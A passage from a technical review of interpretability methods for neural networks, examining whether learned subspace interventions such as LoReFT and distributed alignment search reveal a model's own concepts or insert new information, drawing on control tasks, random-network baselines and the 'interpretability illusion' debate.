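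Orthonormal rows may simply make training more stable. *Beyond Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which applies LoReFT to classifying the nodes of a graph, justifies them on the grounds that they keep the subspace regular and help prevent hidden states from collapsing together. These are sensible technical reasons to use orthonormal rows, but they don't show that the subspace matches the model's own concepts.

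### How papers describe the subspace

*ReFT* claims that a linear subspace spread over many neurons can control behaviour across many tasks, which is a problem for attempts to interpret neurons one at a time. The results support the claim about control. The conclusion makes a bolder claim, that ReFT is "more interpretable than any existing PEFTs" (parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods), but none of the benchmarks measures interpretability. The limitations section, which mentions new causal pathways, is more careful and leaves open why the method works.

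The closest thing to evidence for the bold claim is an experiment on combining skills. *ReFT* split an eight-dimensional subspace into two halves and trained one half on German sentence completions and the other on following English instructions. With both halves active, LLaMA-7B answered English questions with lists of advice in German. This shows that separately trained edits can work together, though *ReFT* gives only sample outputs and no score. In one example, the German half alone answered the question in a single German sentence. The labels "German" and "instructions" come from the training data assigned to each half in advance, and the experiment doesn't test whether the model used either half for anything before the intervention was trained.

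Later papers have often repeated the language of concepts without testing whether it applies. Hill (2025), in *HEFT*, describes ReFT as making precise and interpretable edits to "semantic pathways", but measures only accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions. LoReFT scored 83.4% on these questions, LoRA 85.1%, and the two in succession 85.5%. *FedReFT* (2025) attributes the method's efficiency to the semantic structure of hidden states. *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models* (2025) trains four separate edits, describes their subspaces as specialised, and supports this with a 93.9% win rate in instruction following.

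Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning*. They apply LoReFT to image classifiers that learn a series of tasks, and contrast it with "black-box" changes to weights. In their account, if a model mistakes a Samoyed for a spotted dog, the learned values We + b, where e is the hidden state, stand in for the features of a real Samoyed. They use the logic of an interchange intervention, but the values are learned by gradient descent, and they report only classification accuracy in their experiments.

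Other papers treat the same formula as plain engineering. Bao and colleagues list LoReFT under fine-tuning, separately from steering vectors, which they consider more interpretable. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) formulates steering vectors, LoReFT and LoRA all as interventions on a model's internal vectors. *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the name ReFT for an edit that rescales each neuron and adds a bias, without learning a subspace.

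*From Weights to Activations*, a position paper by Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), argues that steering is a form of model adaptation, like fine-tuning and prompting. It classifies ReFT as steering by optimisation. The paper compares the methods on eight criteria, including reliability, specificity, data efficiency and reversibility, but none concerns whether an edited direction represents anything. It says that steering targets specific causal variables, but also warns that changing a model's behaviour can give a misleading sense of understanding. For a learned edit like LoReFT, the warning seems better supported than the claim about causal variables.

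So authors disagree about whether LoReFT is fine-tuning or steering, and they call it interpretable or not largely according to which label they choose.

### Does a frozen model limit the edit?

The best way to defend learned subspaces is to accept that LoReFT is fine-tuning but reject premise 1 for very small edits. A rank-one edit can't build a German vocabulary or grammar. If it makes the model speak German, the later layers must already have been able to do so, and the edit must have triggered that ability. A small trained edit would then be evidence about the original model in a way that a large weight update isn't.

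*ReFT* tests this with memorisation experiments, although their purpose was to explore the method's capacity. It trains a constant rank-one overwrite, h + Rᵀ(b − Rh), applied at one layer and only at the last token of the prompt. For LLaMA-7B, this intervention has 4,097 trained numbers, 4,096 for the direction and 1 for b. The training goal was to make the model respond to a short meaningless prompt with the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. At most layers, both LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B reproduced up to 2,048 tokens without an error.

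The book was very probably in the model's training data, so the researchers also tried text that could not have been there. Recovery was much worse when they scrambled the book's word order. The models could reproduce sequences of random tokens only up to 128 tokens long.

The difference between 2,048 and 128 supports the defence, because an edit of this size seems to do far more when it can draw on something already in the weights. LoReFT's arithmetic results also suggest a limit. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, LLaMA-7B scored 26.0% with LoReFT and 37.5% with LoRA, which trained about 27 times as many parameters.

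The model had never seen the sequence of 128 random tokens, so the information about it must have come from training the edit. If the tokens were drawn uniformly from LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000, the sequence contains about 1,900 bits, or less than half a bit for each trained number. So a single direction can hold new content, and we can't tell from an edit's success alone whether it triggered something the model had already learned or added something new.

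A second test used 256 prompts that differed only in an ID number, each paired with a random output token. With a single rank-one edit at layer 20, LLaMA-13B recalled nearly all the pairs. *ReFT* takes this as evidence that the hidden state stores token identities on top of one another and that the learned direction partly separates them. The edit's formula suggests a different explanation, because without the term Wh it writes the same value b for all 256 prompts, so the edited coordinate can't encode which token to output. Later layers must select the token using the rest of the hidden state, which still differs from prompt to prompt.

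The *Alice* result also shows that the defence provides little information about location. The text of the book is presumably spread over the model's weights, and the trained direction only triggers the recitation. The edit worked at most layers, so its success at any one layer doesn't show that the book is stored there. The defence can therefore show that the model already had an ability, but not that the subspace already represented a concept, which is the claim in dispute.

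### How far the objection applies to DAS

DAS takes the value it writes from a real source input, so it can't write an arbitrary one. For a fixed source input, its edit is the constant overwrite from the memorisation tests with b = Rh_s, except that in those tests b was learned by gradient descent. DAS also needs this second input every time, so no fixed change to the weights is equivalent to its edit.

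The size of a DAS edit has a strict limit too. Let δ = h_s − h_b be the natural difference between the source and base states. The edit adds PPᵀδ, and projecting a vector onto a subspace never lengthens it, so

‖PPᵀδ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

For a single direction p at an angle θ to δ, the edit has length ‖δ‖ |cos θ|. If p is 60 degrees away from δ, the edit is half as long as δ. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically gives an edit about 1/64 as long as δ. DAS can therefore move a state far only in directions close to the one in which the two real states already differ.

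LoReFT has no such limit on the length of its edit. Luo and colleagues prove a bound on their version of the edit, but when the rows of R are orthonormal, the bound is just the length of We + b − Re. Training sets W and b, so this length has no fixed maximum.

These limits answer the strongest form of the argument that trained interventions are fine-tuning. DAS can't store a passage of text in a free constant, and it can't move a state arbitrarily far from those that real inputs produce.

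Another part of the objection still applies. DAS fits thousands of numbers by gradient descent, and it is trained to find a subspace that controls the model's output, whether or not the model normally uses that subspace. The rotation argument also applies to DAS. The edit depends on P only through PPᵀ, which stays the same when P is rotated to PQ, so the individual columns of P have no meaning of their own when k is 2 or more.

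Real source values don't guarantee a realistic edited state either. In the four-neuron network, the swap along (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) between "Today the author" and "Today the authors" left neurons 1 and 2 at 0.5 each, although they are 0 or 1 in every real sentence. The component along that direction came from one real run and the rest of the state from another, but the two never occur together in a real run. A small edit may also have a large effect if later layers are very sensitive to its direction.

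Premise 2 is therefore only partly true of DAS, because training determines where the intervention writes, but the values it writes come from real inputs. One way to measure how much this restricts DAS in practice is to test how well it can fit arbitrary labels.

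## High accuracy without a meaningful subspace

A high IIA supports the claim that a subspace carries a concept only if the method would have scored lower on a subspace that didn't. If DAS could reach 100% on any network with any labels, a score of 100% would not be evidence about the model being studied. To test this, researchers have trained interventions on arbitrary labels, on networks that never learned the task, and on networks trained to use a different algorithm.

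### Control tasks

The problem first came up with probes. A flexible probe can reach high accuracy by memorising which inputs go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on a *control task*, where the labels are arbitrary, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The gap between real and control performance is the probe's *selectivity*. (The selectivity of an edit is different and concerns side effects on other properties.) If a probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 93% on arbitrary labels, its high accuracy reflects its ability to memorise more than the information in the hidden states.

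CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora and colleagues, applies this idea to interventions. It has 29 tasks, 28 of them adapted from SyntaxGym, an older collection of grammar tests. Each SyntaxGym test has fewer than 50 items, so Arora and colleagues turned the items into templates that generate as many sentence pairs as needed. They ran the tasks on nine models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same data in the same order.

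Seven methods each supplied a single direction for the interchange intervention at every layer and at the end of every region of the sentence. Four use labels: DAS, a linear probe, the difference of means, and linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference of means for variation within each class. Two find structure without labels, and the last uses a random direction. The score for a layer is the log odds-ratio at the best region, and the overall score is the average over layers. Taking the best region makes sense because information about the input has to pass through at least one position in every layer to affect the output.

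For the control task, Arora and colleagues kept the two classes of sentence but replaced the answers with "dog" and "give". In a gender agreement task, for example, "dog" replaced "he" and "give" replaced "she". They subtracted the control task's log odds-ratio from the real task's at each site, then again took the best region and averaged over layers.

| Pythia model | Effect: DAS | Effect: probe | Effect: difference of means | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: probe | Selectivity: difference of means |
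|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS had by far the largest raw effect on every model. On the 6.9B model, its score corresponds to multiplying the odds of the source answer by about 21,000, compared with about 31 for the probe. But the probe is more selective than DAS from 160M upwards, and the difference of means is too from 1.4B upwards.

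These figures also give a lower bound on how well DAS did on the control task. At the regions where its raw effect was largest, its control effect must have averaged at least 9.95 − 2.48 = 7.47 on the 6.9B model, or three quarters of the raw effect. On the 14M model the bound is 2.10, about half. The bound is probably higher on the 6.9B model because larger models have longer hidden states. DAS fits 4,096 numbers on the 6.9B model and only 128 on the 14M model, with 400 training pairs each time.

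In CausalGym's control task, the hidden state does contain the gender of the noun, so the task isn't pure memorisation. Only the link from gender to "dog" and "give" is arbitrary. DAS therefore did well by connecting a real property of the input to words the model doesn't otherwise associate with it. This is direct evidence against the premise that only a subspace the model uses for X would give the output predicted for a change in X.

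But the control result is about the method and doesn't show that any particular DAS direction is wrong. DAS learns a new direction for "dog" and "give", while a probe keeps the same direction because it learns only from the two classes. DAS could find the direction the model uses for gender, then find another for the control task, and still get a low selectivity score. The log odds-ratio also compares only the two answers. If the odds of "dog" over "give" go from 1:10 to 10:1, the score is 4.6, even if the model would almost never output either word.

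### Effects in an untrained model

A newly initialised model has random weights, so it has no grammatical mechanism for an intervention to find. Arora and colleagues nevertheless found that DAS had an effect in an untrained Pythia-1B. Wu and colleagues had found a similar result in 2023 with a variant of DAS.

Different words have different hidden states even in an untrained model, and the random layers above pass some of that difference on to the output. Gradient descent can search for a direction along which the difference happens to favour the desired word, whether or not the model represents the word's meaning.

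The pattern of effects across a sentence may still be informative. Arora and colleagues studied sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which can continue with "any". If the sentence begins with "The" instead, it continues with "some". In the trained model, the effect appeared at "that" in early layers, at "has" in middle layers and at "landed" in later ones. The effects at these intermediate positions emerged at different points in training. DAS and the probe largely agreed on which positions mattered most, although DAS found larger effects everywhere. An effect that emerges at one position at a particular point in training is better evidence of a learned mechanism than one present from the start.

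### Why a flexible map can fit any algorithm

The alignment map in DAS can only rotate the hidden state. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the map can be any invertible function, so that each hidden state corresponds to one set of coordinates and vice versa. Researchers can then swap some of the coordinates and convert the result back into a hidden state, as in DAS.

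Sutter and colleagues proved that, with such maps, every algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
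- The unedited network gives the right answers.

The two-neuron network, which outputs "true" only if both inputs are true, illustrates the proof. One algorithm that gives the right answer for all four inputs first checks whether the two inputs are equal, stores the result as E, and outputs "true" if E and the second input are both true. But the network only adds the values of its two neurons and compares the sum with 1.8, without ever computing E. No linear subspace matches this algorithm on more than 14 of the 16 pairs.

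A non-linear map can match it on all 16. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and let the map re-express the hidden state of input n as the coordinates (n, n). The first coordinate stands for E, and the second is spare. Either one is enough to identify the input. Swapping the first coordinate between two different inputs gives a combination such as (1, 2), which no real input produces. The map can therefore convert it back into any unused hidden state, including one that makes the network output whatever the algorithm predicts:

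| Base | Source | Coordinates after the swap | Output the algorithm predicts | Hidden state assigned to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | true | (2.0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | false | (0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | true | (2.1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 4) | false | (0.6, 0) |

Filling in the other eight combinations in the same way gives an IIA of 100%. The map contains a lookup table for the algorithm, and the network only turns each assigned hidden state into "true" or "false".

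The general proof repeats this step layer by layer. It gives every hidden state that an input actually produces coordinates that each uniquely identify it, which is possible because there are only countably many such states. The swapped combinations are also countable, but uncountably many hidden states produce any given output, so there is always an unused one for each combination. The proof requires the network to solve the task because a swap between identical inputs changes nothing, so the unedited answer must already be correct.

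Most of the assumptions are reasonable for language models. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights give different inputs different hidden states with probability 1, ignoring rounding. The third assumption can fail for rare words, since some models can never rank certain words first.

### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent might never find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues built alignment maps from reversible neural networks, whose layers can be inverted exactly. They compared these maps with linear ones like those of DAS, and measured IIA on new pairs.

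The first task came from the original DAS paper. A small network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons receives four objects and classifies whether the first pair and the second pair have the same relation ("same" or "different"). With linear maps, the variables for the two relations were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first, which could suggest that the network computes the relations early and then combines them. With non-linear maps, this difference vanished, and IIA was close to 100% at every layer. The most flexible map reached over 80% IIA even on a network with random weights.

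The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should answer "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using half of the coordinates. They trained with two passes over a million interventions.

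Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. They also scored well on the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task, though not as well as on the same models with random weights. The 410M model only begins to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training.

Untrained models can score 100% even though they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, because the map can solve the task instead of the model. An interchange intervention between two different sentences mixes their coordinates, and the map can turn the mixture into a hidden state that neither sentence would have produced. The base coordinates identify the two names and the source coordinates identify the order, so the map can work out the answer and write a hidden state that makes the random layers output it.

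One failure involved an algorithm for the first task that stores the whole first object. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million it fitted no more than 55%. The map was probably too small to represent such a complicated function.

### What follows for linear subspaces

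None of this shows that DAS can fit any algorithm to any network. The proof depends on sending each swapped combination to a hidden state of the map's choosing, and a rotation can't do that. With a linear map, the edited state is always a sum of one part of the base state and one part of the source state:

h_new = (I − PPᵀ)h_b + PPᵀh_s

If the answer depends on combining the two parts, for example using the order from one sentence to choose between the names in the other, the later layers have to combine them. A linear map can exploit this computation but can't perform it.

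The results on Pythia-410M fit this account. As the model trained, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed its accuracy on the task, and only came close to 100% at the end. The evidence is even clearer from an experiment in which Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that hadn't appeared in the map's training data:

| Pythia-410M | Names in the test | Non-linear map | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
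| Random weights | seen in training | perfect | well short of perfect |
| Random weights | new | no alignment | no alignment |
| Fully trained | seen in training | perfect | close to perfect |
| Fully trained | new | perfect | fairly high |

On the random model, the non-linear map had apparently learned to handle particular names. On the trained model, it worked for any name, presumably because it could use a mechanism that the model itself applies to all names. The ordinary test set did not reveal this difference because its sentences were new but its names were familiar.

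In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained each network to use one of two algorithms for the same task, so they knew the right answer in advance. The task can be written as "(A and B) or (B and C)" or, equivalently, as "B and (A or C)", where each letter stands for whether two objects are equal. One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C", and the other computes B and "A or C". The researchers then tried to align both algorithms with the trained networks.

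With linear maps at the layer where training had placed the variables, the algorithm each network used scored 100%, while the rival scored about 75% in one network and about 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100%. Linear maps can therefore distinguish two algorithms that give identical answers, at least when the network stores its variables linearly. These networks did so because their training assigned each variable to its own group of neurons, but a network trained in the ordinary way might not store its variables linearly.

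Moderate IIA can be misleading. Half of the test interventions in this experiment left the correct output unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would have scored 50%. The rival algorithm, which was wrong, scored 65 to 75%, and someone without the comparison might have taken that as partial support for it.

Linear maps can have this problem too. Sutter and colleagues found that their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can learn some of the task. The directions that DAS found in the untrained Pythia-1B were also linear. Linear IIA on random models was low, but part of the difference may come from the measure, since the log odds-ratio registers shifts too small to change the answer. A high IIA with a linear map is some evidence about the network, but its strength depends on how high the same method scores when the network can't do the task.

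### Should the map be restricted?

The obvious reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention one motivation from neuroscience, which is that if a linear function can extract some information from a state, later parts of the system can probably extract it easily too. This is plausible for transformers because each layer begins by multiplying hidden states by matrices.

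Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other way. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. They knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear map, though some need several dimensions. If that is still true, using only linear maps misses little for now. But researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, so they would have been unlikely to find variables that need non-linear ones.

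Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because a linear map may miss the model's algorithm while an unrestricted map will find any algorithm. They lean towards the linear representation hypothesis because linear maps followed their models' competence so closely, but they admit that they can't formalize this intuition. Researchers who study probes had the same debate. Their proposals included control tasks, explicit trade-offs between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, and scoring probes by how short a description of the labels they allow, but none of these settled the debate.

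Geiger, Harding and Icard respond by placing the theorem in an older philosophical debate. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle criticised the idea that a physical system implements a program whenever its states can be matched to the program's states in the right order. By that standard, even a rock would implement almost any program, because it passes through a long series of physical states. David Chalmers answered that the system must also have separate parts that affect one another as the program's parts do. The new theorem is a stronger challenge because the alignments it constructs meet this kind of demand, in that a researcher can change one variable without changing the others.

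One example is a circuit that judges whether two pairs stand in the same relation, meaning that both match or neither does. It has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the final answer, but none for whether the second pair matches. With the right map, a researcher can still treat the circuit as checking each pair separately and then comparing the results. But to set "the first pair matches" to false, the researcher has to overwrite the first variable and also change how the circuit computes the final answer, so that it depends only on the second pair. The edit therefore supplies part of the computation it is supposed to reveal.

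Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that such a circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. They attribute the intuition that it doesn't to what we expect of a good explanation. This seems a reasonable use of "implement", but it doesn't justify inferring from a high IIA that a model has its own concept, because the random Pythia models implement the algorithm in this minimal sense about as well as the trained ones.

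They are also somewhat reassured that the required maps are hard to find, since even reversible networks with several layers couldn't learn them. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, the networks failed only for the algorithm that stores the whole first object. For the other algorithms, they learned maps that generalised to new pairs.

Generalisation is therefore a better test than difficulty, but only if the new inputs differ from the training pairs in features the map might depend on. The random model still scored 100% on held-out sentences, but its score fell on held-out names. A researcher who claims to have found a variable for word order should test it on new names, and perhaps also on new sentence structures. The training pairs alone can't show whether the map depends on particular names or structures.

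### Stronger searches and rival solutions

The search for a subspace can also introduce information. Boundless DAS (Wu and colleagues, 2023) learns the number of dimensions by gradient descent instead of leaving it to the researcher. HyperDAS (Sun and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the search with a hypernetwork, a second neural network that produces the settings of the intervention.

Sutter and colleagues cite HyperDAS among the papers raising the concern that such methods insert new information into a model instead of revealing what it already contains. If the second network can see the base and source inputs, it could compute part of the answer itself and encode it in its choice of edit. A higher IIA from a more powerful search could then mean either that the search found a better subspace or that it did more of the task. Running the same search on an untrained model would help distinguish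 the two.

Restricting the search solves only part of the problem, because two algorithms fitted the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues perfectly without any trained map. The researchers count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different subspaces. By this definition, a perfect IIA can't establish that a subspace is *the* place where a model represents a concept, even with the simplest possible map.

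A richer task may rule out more of the alternatives, but large models also have many more subspaces to choose from. A researcher who finds a subspace with high IIA can at least look for others, for example by rerunning DAS from different random starts and checking whether it finds the same subspace.

### Random networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a routine statistical test for these failures. Its title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.

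The paper reproduces the effect with a version of BERT whose weights are random. A simple probe trained on the model's hidden states for 300 film reviews predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. The hidden states preserve information about which words are in a review, and the probe can use it even though the model has learned nothing.

The usual comparison with chance is too lenient, so the paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights, and checking whether the trained network scores higher. For probes, it reports that this test removes some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller.

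Applying the test to DAS would require training a new subspace on each random network. If the trained model scored higher than all of 19 random networks, the result would be significant at the 5% level, since a score drawn from the same distribution would rank first only one time in 20. The non-linear maps for indirect object identification would fail the test on familiar names, because random models already scored 100% on those, but would probably pass on new names.

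For narrower baselines, researchers can randomise only some of the layers, to test whether an effect depends on what those layers learned, or use checkpoints from early in training. Both Arora and colleagues and Sutter and colleagues used early checkpoints. A checkpoint that has learned ordinary word frequencies but not the task is a stricter comparison than random weights, because its hidden states are more like those of the finished model.

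*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such tests a low bar. In the four-neuron network, for example, the dormant neuron 4 would pass easily, even though the network doesn't use it on ordinary inputs. Writing to that neuron controls the verb only through trained output weights, so the same edit would have no reliable effect with random ones. A comparison with random networks can show that an edit depends on something the model learned, but the model may have learned it for another purpose or may never use it the way the edit does.

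## The dormant-pathway objection and the reply to it

In the four-neuron network, an interchange intervention on neuron 4 alone changes nothing, because the neuron is 0 in both the base and the source. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an interchange intervention can activate a dormant neuron if it copies along a direction that also includes a neuron that varies. This weakens the main defence of DAS against the fine-tuning objection, which was that DAS can write only values taken from real inputs.

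Wu, Geiger and colleagues, the developers of DAS, responded in January 2024 with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion", the test used to detect it, and most of the experimental evidence.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

A direction is *causally disconnected* if the output stays the same whatever value the hidden state has along it. A direction is *dormant* if swapping in values from real inputs almost never changes the output, although some other value would change it substantially. Patching along either one alone has little or no effect, because later layers don't use the disconnected direction and the dormant direction has nearly the same value in the base and source inputs.

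Patching along their sum can work. Let u be a disconnected direction that differs between base and source, let v be a dormant direction at right angles to it, and let p = (u + v)/√2. With δ = h_s − h_b as before, v·δ = 0, so the edit is

(p·δ)p = ½(u·δ)u + ½(u·δ)v

The first term has no effect on the output. The second moves the hidden state along v by half the difference between base and source along u. So the intervention reads the concept from u, which the model ignores, and writes it to v, along which real inputs never move the hidden state.

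Equal parts of u and v give the strongest edit. If p = u cos α + v sin α, the movement along v is (u·δ) cos α sin α, which reaches its maximum of half of u·δ at 45 degrees. Because of this limit, the patch works only some of the time in the four-neuron network. Patching along neurons 3 and 4 together moves neuron 4 by 0.5. For a plural base and a singular source, neurons 1 and 4 then add up to 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so the verb correctly becomes singular. For a singular base and a plural source, they also add up to 0.5, so the verb wrongly stays singular.

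### A network with three units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Unit 1 is disconnected, unit 2 is dormant, and unit 3 appears to carry the signal. Suppose the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 5, so a successful patch should change the output from 1 to 5. Copying unit 3's value from the source run gives the hidden state (1, 0, 5) and the output 5.

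Copying along (1, 1, 0)/√2 works equally well. The difference δ is (4, 0, 4), the edit is (2, 2, 0), and the new hidden state is (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although unit 3 still has its base value of 1. The same calculation gives the source's value for every pair of numbers, because the projection halves the difference and the weight of 2 on the dormant unit doubles it again. A test that compares only inputs and outputs therefore can't distinguish the two directions.

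Wu and colleagues object that the second direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, does carry x. If this direction and (−1, 1, 0)/√2 replace the first two axes, the network computes its output as x − x + x. The three terms come from the second direction, the other new axis and unit 3, in that order. Patching along the second direction replaces only the first term, so the output becomes x′ − x + x = x′. On this view, the network contains more than one valid copy of x, and the intervention has found one of them.

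Makelov and colleagues accept that one can't tell from the toy network which direction is the real one. They give another set of axes, made up of the suspect direction, a disconnected direction and a dormant direction. In these axes the suspect direction looks like the sound one, and unit 3 is a mixture of the other two. Calling unit 3 the true carrier therefore assumes that the network's original units are the right ones to analyse.

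Makelov and colleagues justify a similar assumption for real models by noting that a transformer consists of separate parts, such as attention heads and MLPs, which many studies have found do different kinds of work. *An Interpretability Illusion for Activation Patching of Arbitrary Subspaces* (Lange, Makelov and Nanda, 2023), an earlier forum post on the same results, maps the toy network onto GPT-2. The disconnected and dormant units correspond to directions inside an MLP, while the unit that carries the signal corresponds to the output of attention heads, which passes around the MLP in the residual stream.

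### The name task in GPT-2

The MLP in each layer of GPT-2 Small takes a token's 768 numbers from the residual stream, computes the activations of 3,072 neurons, and multiplies them by a matrix W to get 768 numbers that it adds back to the stream. W must send a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. This subspace is its *null space*, and every direction in it is disconnected. The MLP can affect later layers only through the directions perpendicular to the null space, which make up the *row space*.

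The experiment again uses indirect object identification. Each sentence names two people, such as Mary and John, and stops where John is giving something to the other person, so the correct next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier analysed how GPT-2 Small does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record in the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read this information, attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributes little.

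Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. A successful patch makes the model treat the repeated name as if it were in the other position, so it should answer "John". The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that hadn't appeared in training.

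Besides IIA, they measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. The logit difference is the logarithm of the odds of "Mary" over "John", and the main score is

decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it)

A patch with no effect scores 0%, and one that brings the two names level scores 100%.

| What the patch copies from the source | Decrease in logit difference | IIA |
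|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Copying the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but copying a single direction from the same neurons removed nearly half of its preference. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in the null space, even though this part can't influence the output by itself. The residual direction kept about nine tenths of its effect in the same test, and it also passed other checks. (No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later layer,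 so for these rows they used the directions that three of the name-copying heads don't read.)

Other measurements fit the account that the learned MLP direction combines a disconnected part and a dormant part. Its null-space part has length 0.65 and its row-space part has length 0.75, close to the equal mixture that should have the strongest effect. The null-space part separates the two name orders much more clearly than the row-space part. The patch makes the MLP write a strong signal into the direction that the later heads read, where it otherwise writes little information about name order.

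Wu and colleagues object that differences in how activations are distributed can't support causal claims, since a neuron can correlate strongly with a concept yet have little effect on the output. They are right in general, but the argument here doesn't rest on distributions alone. It follows from the matrix W that the null-space part is disconnected. Patching the row-space part directly tests how dormant it is, and the result of 13.5% shows that it is only approximately dormant.

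In the most telling experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change in its output to the output of the real layer 8 MLP. This reduced the logit difference more than the original direction did. The effect therefore doesn't require anything the layer 8 MLP learned. It seems to need only an MLP placed between heads that write the name order and heads that read it.

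### What an accuracy of 4% means

Wu and colleagues focus on the MLP direction's low IIA. GPT-2 completed about 91.6% of the sentences correctly, but the patch produced the predicted answer only 4.2% of the time. In their work on the language model Alpaca, by comparison, IIA stayed around 85% even on inputs unlike those used in training. They take the 4% to mean that DAS found no relevant structure in this MLP, which they consider the right answer. Repeating the experiment gave them similar scores of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

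They also argue that the logit-difference score can make an unimportant change look large. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50%, although the model's behaviour has barely changed.

This example shows that ratios can mislead, but it doesn't describe GPT-2. The average logit difference before patching was about 3.3, so the model favoured the right name by odds of roughly 27 to 1. A decrease of 46.7% would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that four heads write the name order and three others do most of the reading, so we shouldn't expect any single component to reverse the answer. Three components with effects this large would together reverse it reliably.

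An IIA near zero at one component doesn't show that the component plays no part in the task. Wu and colleagues trained a DAS direction separately on each attention head in layer 8, and every head had an IIA of 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the name order. Heads 6 and 10 together still scored below 20%, although the attention output of the whole layer reached about 48%.

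Even so, the IIA objection limits what the name experiment establishes. The experiment shows that DAS can find a direction with a substantial effect in an MLP that the model doesn't use for this purpose, but not that DAS can reach a score there that its users would normally report as a discovery. A larger subspace of 100 dimensions in the MLP narrowed the gap only slightly, with a decrease of 62% and an IIA of 13%.

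### Checking the row-space test

The row-space test compares a patch along a learned direction p with a patch along its row-space part, p_r. A much smaller effect with p_r suggests that the original patch depended on values from the null space. Wu and colleagues argue that the test would reject good directions. Real hidden states vary in many directions, and that variation need not be perpendicular to the null space of the next matrix.

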